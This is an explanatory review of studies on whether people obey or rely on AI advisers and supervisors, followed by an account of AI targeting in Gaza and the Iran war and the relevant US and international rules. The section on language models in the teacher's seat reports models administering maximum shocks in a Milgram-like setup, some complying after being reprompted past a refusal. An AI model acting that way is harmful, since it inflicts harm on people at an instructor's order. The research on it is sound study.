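The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people trust a machine more than a person. Participants might have changed just as many answers if a human had disagreed with them in the same way. The researchers also say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. Participants had to remember a symbol, whereas identifying a target can involve judging whether a man in a video is carrying a weapon.

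### Cadets who could check the answer

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on a task where people could often see the right answer for themselves. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries and with some university education, who had done the same task.

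Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human. The cadets, however, switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained as when they read that the testing and training were still under way. The civilians switched almost equally often in both cases.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see every feature they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

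Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. This probably exaggerates the aversion. The number of trials they analyzed roughly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and to have counted keeping a correct answer in those trials as rejecting advice. For the same reason, the 8 and 18 percent cannot be compared with the rates in the drone experiments, which count only disagreements.

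The researchers suggest that education at West Point, including lessons on AI, may have helped the cadets resist the AI's bad advice. Their own analysis gives this little support, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow bad advice. The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians, though the difference in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

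Trainee officers in Australia paid even less attention to AI. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had them play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In short films, a stranger appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. The participants had to decide whether to shoot under Australia's rules of engagement. Some films had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

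The labels had no significant effect on the 54 people in the first round, held in 2024. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 people. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

Correct labels should have helped most in one set of films where the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, because many people shot the person holding it. Using a model, the researchers estimated that replacing a rifle with the camera cut the chance of a correct decision from 94 to 32 percent in the clear films. But participants were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones, and people who feel sure of what they see have little reason to read a label. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed an effect of five or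 ten percentage points.

### Advice on a moral choice

Unlike identifying an aircraft, deciding whose lives to put first may have no right answer, in which case an adviser can offer only an argument or an opinion. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied such advice with 62 US cadets. For three months, either a human or a robot assistant had helped the cadets with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a command exercise.

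The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from letting all six million soldiers die to save the civilians, to letting all four million civilians die to save the soldiers. After their first choice, the cadets read a recommendation from their assistant to keep total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians. They chose again, read a recommendation to protect civilians instead, and chose a third time.

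The first recommendation changed the choices of 10 of the 21 cadets with a human assistant and 20 of the 41 with a robot. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their choice again after the second recommendation. The human and the robot were almost equally persuasive, but with groups this small, the true difference could be up to about 26 percentage points in either direction.

Few cadets seem to have acted out of obedience. At most 8 percent of their written explanations said, in effect, that they had followed orders. Many repeated the assistant's argument that fewer people would die, and may have found it convincing regardless of who made it. Some were scathing about the assistant. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another dismissed the human assistant as an idiot.

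All the cadets received advice, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their choice without it. People who have to answer the same question again right after a recommendation may assume that the researchers expect a different answer. That could also explain why nearly everyone who changed their choice once did so again.

In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who weighed an attack against the risk to bystanders. They worked without AI, with an AI that favored attacking, and with one that favored restraint. The AIs influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none.

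These cadets felt less responsible even though the AI gave them no orders. Milgram would have expected this feeling in people under orders, but it can also occur when people merely share a decision with a machine, so it is poor evidence that they are obeying the machine.

Every military participant in these experiments was a cadet or trainee officer, and only four of the 81 Australians reported any combat experience. Operators who review targets for a living might be better at spotting bad recommendations, or they might have grown used to approving recommendations.

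### Why people resisted the coach and followed the adviser

The radar coach asked people to give up time for more practice, though their scores indicated that they were ready for the test and they had little to gain. In the drone task, people wanted the right answer but had only a faint memory to rely on. The robot seemed to have information they lacked, and they lost nothing by changing an answer.

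If this explanation is right, people should rely less on advice when they can judge for themselves. The cadets at West Point could check the aircraft's features and rarely gave in to bad advice. The Australians felt sure of what they had seen and largely ignored the labels. People in the drone experiments rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100 and switched often. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is a reason to measure the operator's uncertainty.

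It may also explain why a human had such a large advantage as a coach and almost none as an adviser. Refusing a person sitting beside you is awkward, but keeping your own answer on a quiz offends nobody, and good information is equally useful from any source. However, the West Point experiment was not a strong test of human influence, because the "human analyst" was only a description on a screen and could exert no more social pressure than the algorithm.

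The two main experiments have no common scale, so they don't show that machines are weak at giving orders and strong at giving advice. Haring and colleagues measured minutes of extra work, and their robots look weak because participants worked longer for a human. Holbrook and colleagues measured the share of answers that people changed. They had no human for comparison, which makes their robots look strong.

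A different measure could reverse the impression. Of the 40 civilians who had a robot coach, 38 (95 percent) examined at least one more image after they first asked to move on, which could be counted as giving in to the robot. If a human adviser had changed 90 percent of the answers in the drone task, the robot's 58 to 67 percent would have suggested that people resisted it.

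## Chatbots and AI supervisors as the source of instructions, 2023 to 2026

Most of the robots in the earlier experiments could barely argue, because they repeated scripted sentences or waited while a hidden person chose a reply. A chatbot can answer almost any objection immediately, which might make it harder to refuse, but few of the studies since 2023 have tested this. In most of them, the "AI" was a name attached to a rule, an email in an imagined office or a set of recordings. Only one clearly had a conversational program give the instructions, and its abstract mentions no human experimenter for comparison.

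The results depend on the task. People followed a harmless rule about equally often whether they thought ChatGPT or another person had chosen it. When the instructions were to do something morally good or bad, people complied less with an AI supervisor than with a human one.

### AI supervisors and moral requests

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Participants followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less than those from a human one. The difference varied with participants' age and general tendency to comply without dissent.

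The first experiment suggested that perceived mind, or how far people believe a supervisor can think and feel, helps explain the difference. The researchers then varied perceived mind, once between two AI supervisors and once between two human ones. In the fourth experiment, participants still resisted the AI supervisor more than the human one when they had money at stake, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to hypothetical choices.

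These experiments come fairly close to testing obedience, because most people would rather not carry out an unethical instruction. But participants who refused a supervisor did not risk their jobs or have to face that supervisor the next morning.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found a similar reluctance when the AI recommended doing good instead of giving bad orders. They ran six experiments with between 172 and 330 people each, for a total of 1,642 including 179 people in pilot studies. Participants imagined working for a company and planned a good deed, such as volunteering or giving part of a bonus to a colleague in trouble. A supervisor then recommended an amount, and participants could change their plan. The supervisor was either a person, such as "Manager Wang," or a program, such as "Algorithm CSD300."

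Xu and colleagues scored how far each person moved from the first plan toward the recommendation, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full acceptance).

| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walking 98,000 steps in a week for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
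| Giving 5,600 yuan after an earthquake, when the supervisor would judge the donation | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan toward a child's heart surgery | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The direction of the difference is consistent, but its size is uncertain because the score can take extreme values. Someone who first planned to give 5,500 yuan, read the recommendation of 5,600 and then gave 6,000 would score 5. Such scores may explain why the average for one human supervisor was above 1. In the first experiment, the difference was barely significant, and not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

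Nobody in these scenarios had to obey. In the step-counting experiment, the supervisor reminded people that they were free to choose, and people in a pilot study rated the company activities as voluntary. The experiments therefore measured only people's intention to comply with a suggestion. Menne's experiment with the toy dinosaur showed that intentions can be poor predictors of behavior.

### Worrying about the boss's opinion

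Xu and colleagues think people followed the AI less because they worried less about how it would evaluate them. To test this, they told some participants in the earthquake scenario that the supervisor would include the donation in a personal evaluation, and told the others that it would evaluate only their work. The human supervisor had more influence than the AI when the donation counted toward the evaluation, but there was no significant difference when it didn't.

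This fits the view that people obey partly to avoid another person's disapproval. It also suggests that an AI has more influence when it can affect someone's record. Being judged affected scores more than whether the supervisor was human. Across both kinds of supervisor, the average score was 0.61 when the donation counted and 0.26 when it did not.

Worry about being judged is probably not the whole explanation. It accounted statistically for about a tenth of the difference between the supervisors in the experiment about a team member in hardship, and about two-fifths in the one about heart surgery. Lanz and colleagues had identified perceived mind as an explanation. In the hardship experiment, perceived mind as a whole did not significantly explain the difference, but one part of it did, the supervisor's apparent ability to think, plan and communicate.

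### A costly rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) measured behavior with real money. They recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button marked "Stop."

Participants were also given a rule to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen had turned into a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who followed the rule lost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Participants did not know in advance how long they would have to wait. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another American Prolific user had chosen it.

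When the rule was attributed to ChatGPT, 64.3 percent of participants followed it, compared with 63.9 percent when it was attributed to a person. With nearly 490 people in each group, this is much stronger evidence of equality than the robot shock experiment, in which 18 of the 20 participants in each group obeyed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in favor of the human to about 6 in favor of ChatGPT. The human advantage of 12 points in the Polish file-renaming experiment lies well outside that interval.

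Overall, participants did not follow the human's rule more often than ChatGPT's, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They did feel closer to the human, a fellow Prolific user, rating their closeness at 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 3.9 for ChatGPT. Those who felt closer to whoever had set their rule were more willing to follow it if they expected others to follow it or to disapprove of breaking it.

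One reason may be that people followed the rule itself and gave little thought to who set it. In earlier experiments with the same task, the experimenter set the rule and about 58 percent of people followed it. When another Prolific user set it, 55 percent did.

ChatGPT also played a very small part. The researchers described the task to it 100 times and asked whether it would introduce the rule, and it answered yes 45 times. It did not invent the rule or speak to the participants, who may reasonably have seen the rule as part of the researchers' experiment, whoever it was attributed to.

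The comparison with a human was also undemanding, because a fellow Prolific user has no special right to give orders. The result therefore does not show that ChatGPT has the authority of a boss or a scientist. Following the rule also cost participants less than it seems, because they were paid for only one of four tasks, selected at random. If each task was equally likely to be selected, waiting for the plus sign cost them about 30 cents on average. Many would probably have preferred to keep the money, but nobody insisted that they continue. They were complying with a rule, and their conflict was probably milder than the one Milgram's participants faced at the first cry of pain.

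### A chatbot that told people to cheat

The last of the six studies in *When Humans Obey AI* is closer to Milgram's design. A chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a die-roll task. In such tasks, participants usually report their own rolls and can earn more by lying.

The preprint's six studies included 972 people in total, and most of the studies were used to develop a ten-item questionnaire about obedience to AI. People with higher scores behaved more dishonestly when the chatbot told them to cheat. The abstract doesn't give a cheating rate. It also doesn't mention a group with a human experimenter or a group given no instructions, so it provides no evidence that the chatbot caused anyone to cheat.

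According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, about 5 percent of people cheated when they did such a task themselves. When people acted for someone else who told them to cheat as much as possible, about 25 to 40 percent did so. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that the people given these instructions had a financial incentive to follow them. A chatbot experiment would need its own measurements of both rates, because the payments and the wording of the instructions can change how many people cheat.

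The link with the questionnaire could also have another cause. High scorers tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad," a group of personality traits that includes narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others. Such people might cheat more even without instructions. The researchers propose two motives for obeying AI, one based on submission and the other on exploiting people. Someone with the second motive may welcome the chatbot's instruction as an excuse.

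Researchers could separate obedience from ordinary dishonesty by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that tells them to cheat, one that tells them to be honest, or one that only explains the task. If people who scored high on the questionnaire cheated more than others only when the chatbot told them to, the questionnaire would measure something about obedience. If they cheated more in every group, it would mainly identify people who are willing to cheat.

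An instruction to cheat also differs from an order to hurt someone because it can benefit the participant. The Decoder's *Study* describes an earlier dice game in which advice written by GPT-2, a much weaker program than GPT-4o, tempted people to behave dishonestly even when they knew its source. People may lose their reluctance to follow an AI on moral matters when it recommends something they already want to do.

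### When the AI gives reasons

A chatbot may be more influential than a scripted robot because it can explain itself. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested the effect of giving reasons on 165 people in Russia. Participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, the other answers they heard went against what people like them normally choose.

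Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and gave their own answers after four of the actors. Others heard answers from what they thought was an AI, either with no explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered alone. The supposed AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, played by a hidden person. Like Milgram's tape recorder, it could not respond to objections.

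The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that gave only answers. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the averages were 1.23 with reasons and 1.56 without. The average with a human majority was 1.12, not significantly different from the AI with reasons. But with about 41 people in each group, the human majority could still have been considerably more influential.

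The actors on the call gave only their answers, so their influence came from how many of them there were. The AI's influence came at least partly from its arguments, and a person offering the same arguments might have been just as persuasive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people defer to an AI as they would to a human, though it is good evidence that an AI has more influence when it gives reasons.

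Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI, the figure was 2.6 percent when it gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it did not. People in the human group apparently often repeated the others' answer aloud and then wrote what they thought. One participant who disagreed with the AI explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

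This is some of the clearest evidence that machines exert less social pressure than people. It also suggests that when people go along with a machine, they are more likely to believe it. Venerina and colleagues think AI reasoning might therefore change attitudes for longer. They did not test this, and people may have written what they had just said simply to be consistent.

Nobody in this experiment received an order. Participants who agreed with the AI because they found its reasons persuasive were relying on advice, much like those in the simulated drone strikes. Others complied, going along with the actors against their own view.

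### Friendly and robotic voices

If people obey to avoid a confrontation, a more humanlike machine should be harder to refuse. Xu and colleagues found some support for this in their last experiment, which compared a human supervisor with two AI supervisors. One AI was called "Archie" and gave a friendly introduction in the first person. The other was called "Algorithm CyBer" and described as "it." Archie scored 0.62, about two-thirds of the way from CyBer's 0.42 to the human's 0.72.

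Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, in which people liked humanlike agents better but were influenced more by robotic ones. When people answered trivia questions and then saw an AI's answer, those who found the agent more humanlike changed their answers less. The robotic agent also had more influence on moral questions, such as what to do after a restaurant charges too little. In a game where each player could cooperate or not, people cooperated less and less with the humanlike agent but cooperated at a steady rate with the robotic one. In a simulated self-driving car, though, they did not consistently obey either agent.

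The university's account gives no sample sizes or figures and mentions no human comparison. It also uses "obey" to describe changing an answer to a trivia question, which is reliance on advice rather than obedience. Scott-Sharoni's findings suggest that people see machines as more objective than humans, which could make a robotic voice a more convincing adviser.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Archie was a boss and the Georgia Tech agents were mostly advisers or partners. Employees want to impress a supervisor, and a humanlike supervisor seems more capable of forming an opinion of them, whereas someone answering a trivia question mainly wants to be right. This is only a guess, since no experiment has given the same agent both roles.

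### Language models in the teacher's seat

Some recent experiments have reversed the roles and made language models take the orders. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) had 11 models play the teacher in 2,640 runs, with scripted messages for the experimenter and the learner. Most models reached or came close to the last of 12 shock buttons. Some refusals were not in the required format, so the program prompted the model again, and the model sometimes complied. Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it* describes a similar experiment at the University of Haifa, in which 79 percent of 80 runs ended at 450 volts. These results are important for deciding what AI systems should be allowed to do on their own, but they are not evidence about whether people obey models.

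### Does conversation make a machine harder to refuse?

The studies that compared an AI with a human differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why people gave the AI as much weight as the human in one study and less in others.

| Study | Human used for comparison | What was at stake | Influence of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues | A supervisor | Unethical instructions, with money at stake in one of four experiments | Lower |
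| Xu and colleagues | A supervisor | Imagined time, effort or money for a good cause | Lower |
| Suri and colleagues | Another participant | A small amount of real money | About equal |
| Venerina and colleagues | Six people on a call | Answers to imagined moral dilemmas | Lower without reasons, similar with them |

The results may differ because people accept that a program can set an arbitrary rule but not that it can tell them what is right. They may also differ because the first two studies compared the AI with a boss, while the coins task compared it with a stranger, who would have less authority. Researchers could test these explanations separately by attributing the coin rule to a human supervisor, an AI supervisor or a stranger, and by making the rule harm someone in some versions.

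None of these comparisons shows whether conversation increases obedience. No published experiment seems to have used a conversational AI to run Milgram's full shock procedure, or even the 150-volt version. The Polish robot experiment of 2023 is still the closest to such a test.

A useful first test could have participants rename files instead of giving shocks. Their instructions would come from a chatbot that answers their objections, the same chatbot limited to four fixed prods, or a person typing in an identical chat window. Comparing the two chatbots would show how answering objections affects obedience, and comparing them with the person would show whether it matters that the supervisor is human.

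A chatbot running such an experiment might respond to "I'd like to stop" by agreeing that the participant has done enough, a problem Milgram never had. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, and Georgia Tech notes that OpenAI had to scale back a version of ChatGPT that was too agreeable. The chatbot's replies would also vary from person to person, as the hidden controller's did in Manitoba, but researchers would have a complete record of them. They could use it to check whether people stayed because the chatbot had answered their objections well or because it kept asking.

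## What operators of AI targeting systems are told to do

The Israeli and US militaries both say that humans decide whether to carry out the strikes their AI systems recommend. But an Israeli intelligence officer described to journalists spending about 20 seconds on each recommended person, and Pentagon investigators reportedly found that overreliance on AI contributed to a missile strike on an Iranian school. These accounts are mostly about checks that people skipped or were not told to make. None describes an operator who wanted to reject a target but followed the AI's recommendation anyway.

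### From data to strike

Armed forces call the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result of the attack a kill chain, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. The details differ between countries and are partly secret, but under US doctrine a planned strike goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software combines data from sources such as drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications.
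2. The software, an analyst or both propose a target, which may be a person, a building or a vehicle.
3. Analysts check whether the information about the target is correct and up to date.
4. Planners and military lawyers check whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own limits on when its forces may fire.
5. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the target, and staff assign a weapon to it.
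6. A crew carries out the attack unless new information gives them a reason to stop, and analysts then assess the damage.

An operator may be the analyst who checks the information, the planner, or the officer who approves the strike. Staff can spend weeks on a planned strike, but they may have only minutes for the same checks if the target is moving.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what operators see in the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, made by Palantir. Maven shows the battlefield on a single display. It can list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. For each target, it suggests which unit should attack, with what weapon and from which direction, and the officer chooses by clicking. After the strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list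 within minutes.

This makes it quick to act on a target, but checking the information behind it may take extra work. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, specialists can compare old and new satellite images of a site for changes, but it seems someone has to request the comparison.

A recommendation may also depend on several AI programs, each using the results of the one before. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warns that the programs' flaws build on each other. If three programs were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

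An operator who doubts a target can reject it or ask for more intelligence, and a commander can take it off the list. If analysts establish that a building is a school or hospital, it should go on a no-strike list. The robot in Manitoba argued with people who wanted to quit, but nothing in the published descriptions of Maven suggests that it does this with operators who reject a target. Neither military has published how often its operators reject recommendations, or how superiors treat those who reject many.

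### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-documented case of operators approving targets with little checking, although the evidence comes mainly from anonymous testimony. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets. According to Common Dreams, it recommended dozens in a single day. Another system, Lavender, marked people as targets.

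Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

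The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and in effect asked them to treat its output as an order. They did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer told +972 Magazine that people often served only as a "rubber stamp," and reported personally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

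That check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man with no link to Hamas. If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake, and the check would have let through all the men among them. Nobody outside the military knows how many of these people it attacked.

The Conversation reports that, before Abraham's article, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target the AI produced. This supports the claim that reviews were cursory, but it is also anonymous testimony. Fortune (2024) notes that Abraham's article names none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

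The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this description in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that IDF directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

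Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that in both accounts, software gathers the data and a human then confirms the target. The accounts disagree about how thoroughly the human checks it. The IDF's reply doesn't settle this, because officers in a particular unit may have permission to skip a thorough check that a directive requires. The British defense institute RUSI concluded, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

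### Maven, from drone footage to the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find militants in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

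In this case the recommendation was about something nobody had seen, so the commander had no earlier judgment to compare it with. Shabibi also analyzed US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. But the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis cannot show that it increased harm either.

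By 2026, Maven had become part of everyday work in the US military. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, on the pace of the attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a figure for the first day that includes Israeli strikes.

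| Period | Targets struck | Average time between targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds | O'Connor |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 2.9 minutes | Stanley's declaration, in Schogol |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | Stanley, in Harper |

These averages are a poor guide to how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked in parallel and the military can prepare targets long before a war. The Pentagon has not published review times, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

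Vision of Humanity reports that in an army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the new goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That would give each person 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work equally. Vision of Humanity suggests that the military reached this goal in Iran, citing Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander, who said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. But Cooper was describing the software's speed, which doesn't show how fast people made decisions.

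Accounts also differ on how much of the target selection was done by Claude, a language model from Anthropic that the military had linked to Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that other companies, including OpenAI, have taken over its role.

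### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so accounts of what went wrong come from unnamed officials.

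The reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. US databases listed the school's site as an Iranian naval facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not compare satellite images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

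Accounts differ on whether the software warned anyone. 凤凰网 reports that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency."

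Both accounts may be true. A program can warn that a record is several years old without detecting that the building it describes has become a school. The staff who expected Maven to find such errors showed automation bias. The officials who ignored the alerts may have done so because they were in a hurry or because their superiors wanted targets quickly. Only pressure from superiors would suggest obedience, and the accounts do not establish that there was any.

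Maven's role is also unclear. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Software that ranks sites already in a military database could have recommended the school without causing the original mistake.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's main databases. The military has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets again before a strike. These changes could prevent another such error, but they may also give operators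 a new reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to approve.

### What US rules say about human judgment

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treats the directive as current in July 2026 and notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive sets no minimum review time and does not specify what an operator has to check.

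The directive is written for weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy. Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, so the directive arguably does not cover Maven. An operator reviewing its recommendations relies more on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's own procedures.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the phrase about human judgment into law and extend it to military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders and operators would bear "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses. If the records included operators' decisions, investigators could see how long people spent on each target and how often they overruled the software.

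The same bill urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as it can. President Trump also ordered the military that month to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

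### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

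The duty to verify targets falls on people. An operator who has the power to approve a target helps decide on the attack and cannot hand that duty over to a program. Using software to help is legal, and may be part of taking every feasible precaution if it finds errors that people miss.

"Feasible" is the difficult word. It means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A soldier under fire may have only seconds to decide, but officers working through a list of suspects at their desks usually have longer, unless their superiors set a pace that leaves no time. At an hour per name, 200 analysts could have examined all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about five weeks. An hour might not have been enough, and Israel may not have had 200 analysts to spare, but on these figures, spending 20 seconds per name seems to have been partly a choice about staff and speed.

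The protocol also says that, in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian and a school is presumed not to be in military use. These presumptions protect people only if someone has a doubt. In Minab, the database listed the site as a naval facility, so a reviewer who checked only the database had no reason to apply them.

### Orders, and who gives them

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and can be punished for refusing them. But they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that any reasonable person would recognize as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Soldiers who obey such an order can't use it as a defense in court.

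In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. The military court that convicted several of the officers wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it, an image now well known in Israeli law. Under a similar test in American military law, a soldier can plead that they were following orders unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

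This rule gives operators little help with an ordinary targeting error. An order to bomb a building listed in the file as a naval facility looks lawful, even if the building is a school. An operator who suspects that the file is wrong can ask for another check. Refusing outright is a personal risk, because American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who disobeys has to be right that the order was unlawful.

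An order in this sense comes from a person with authority over the soldier, so a machine's output is not an order. An operator who rejects a recommendation from Maven is therefore not disobeying an order, unless a commander has ordered operators to accept its recommendations. An officer who only has permission to accept them without checking is still free to check.

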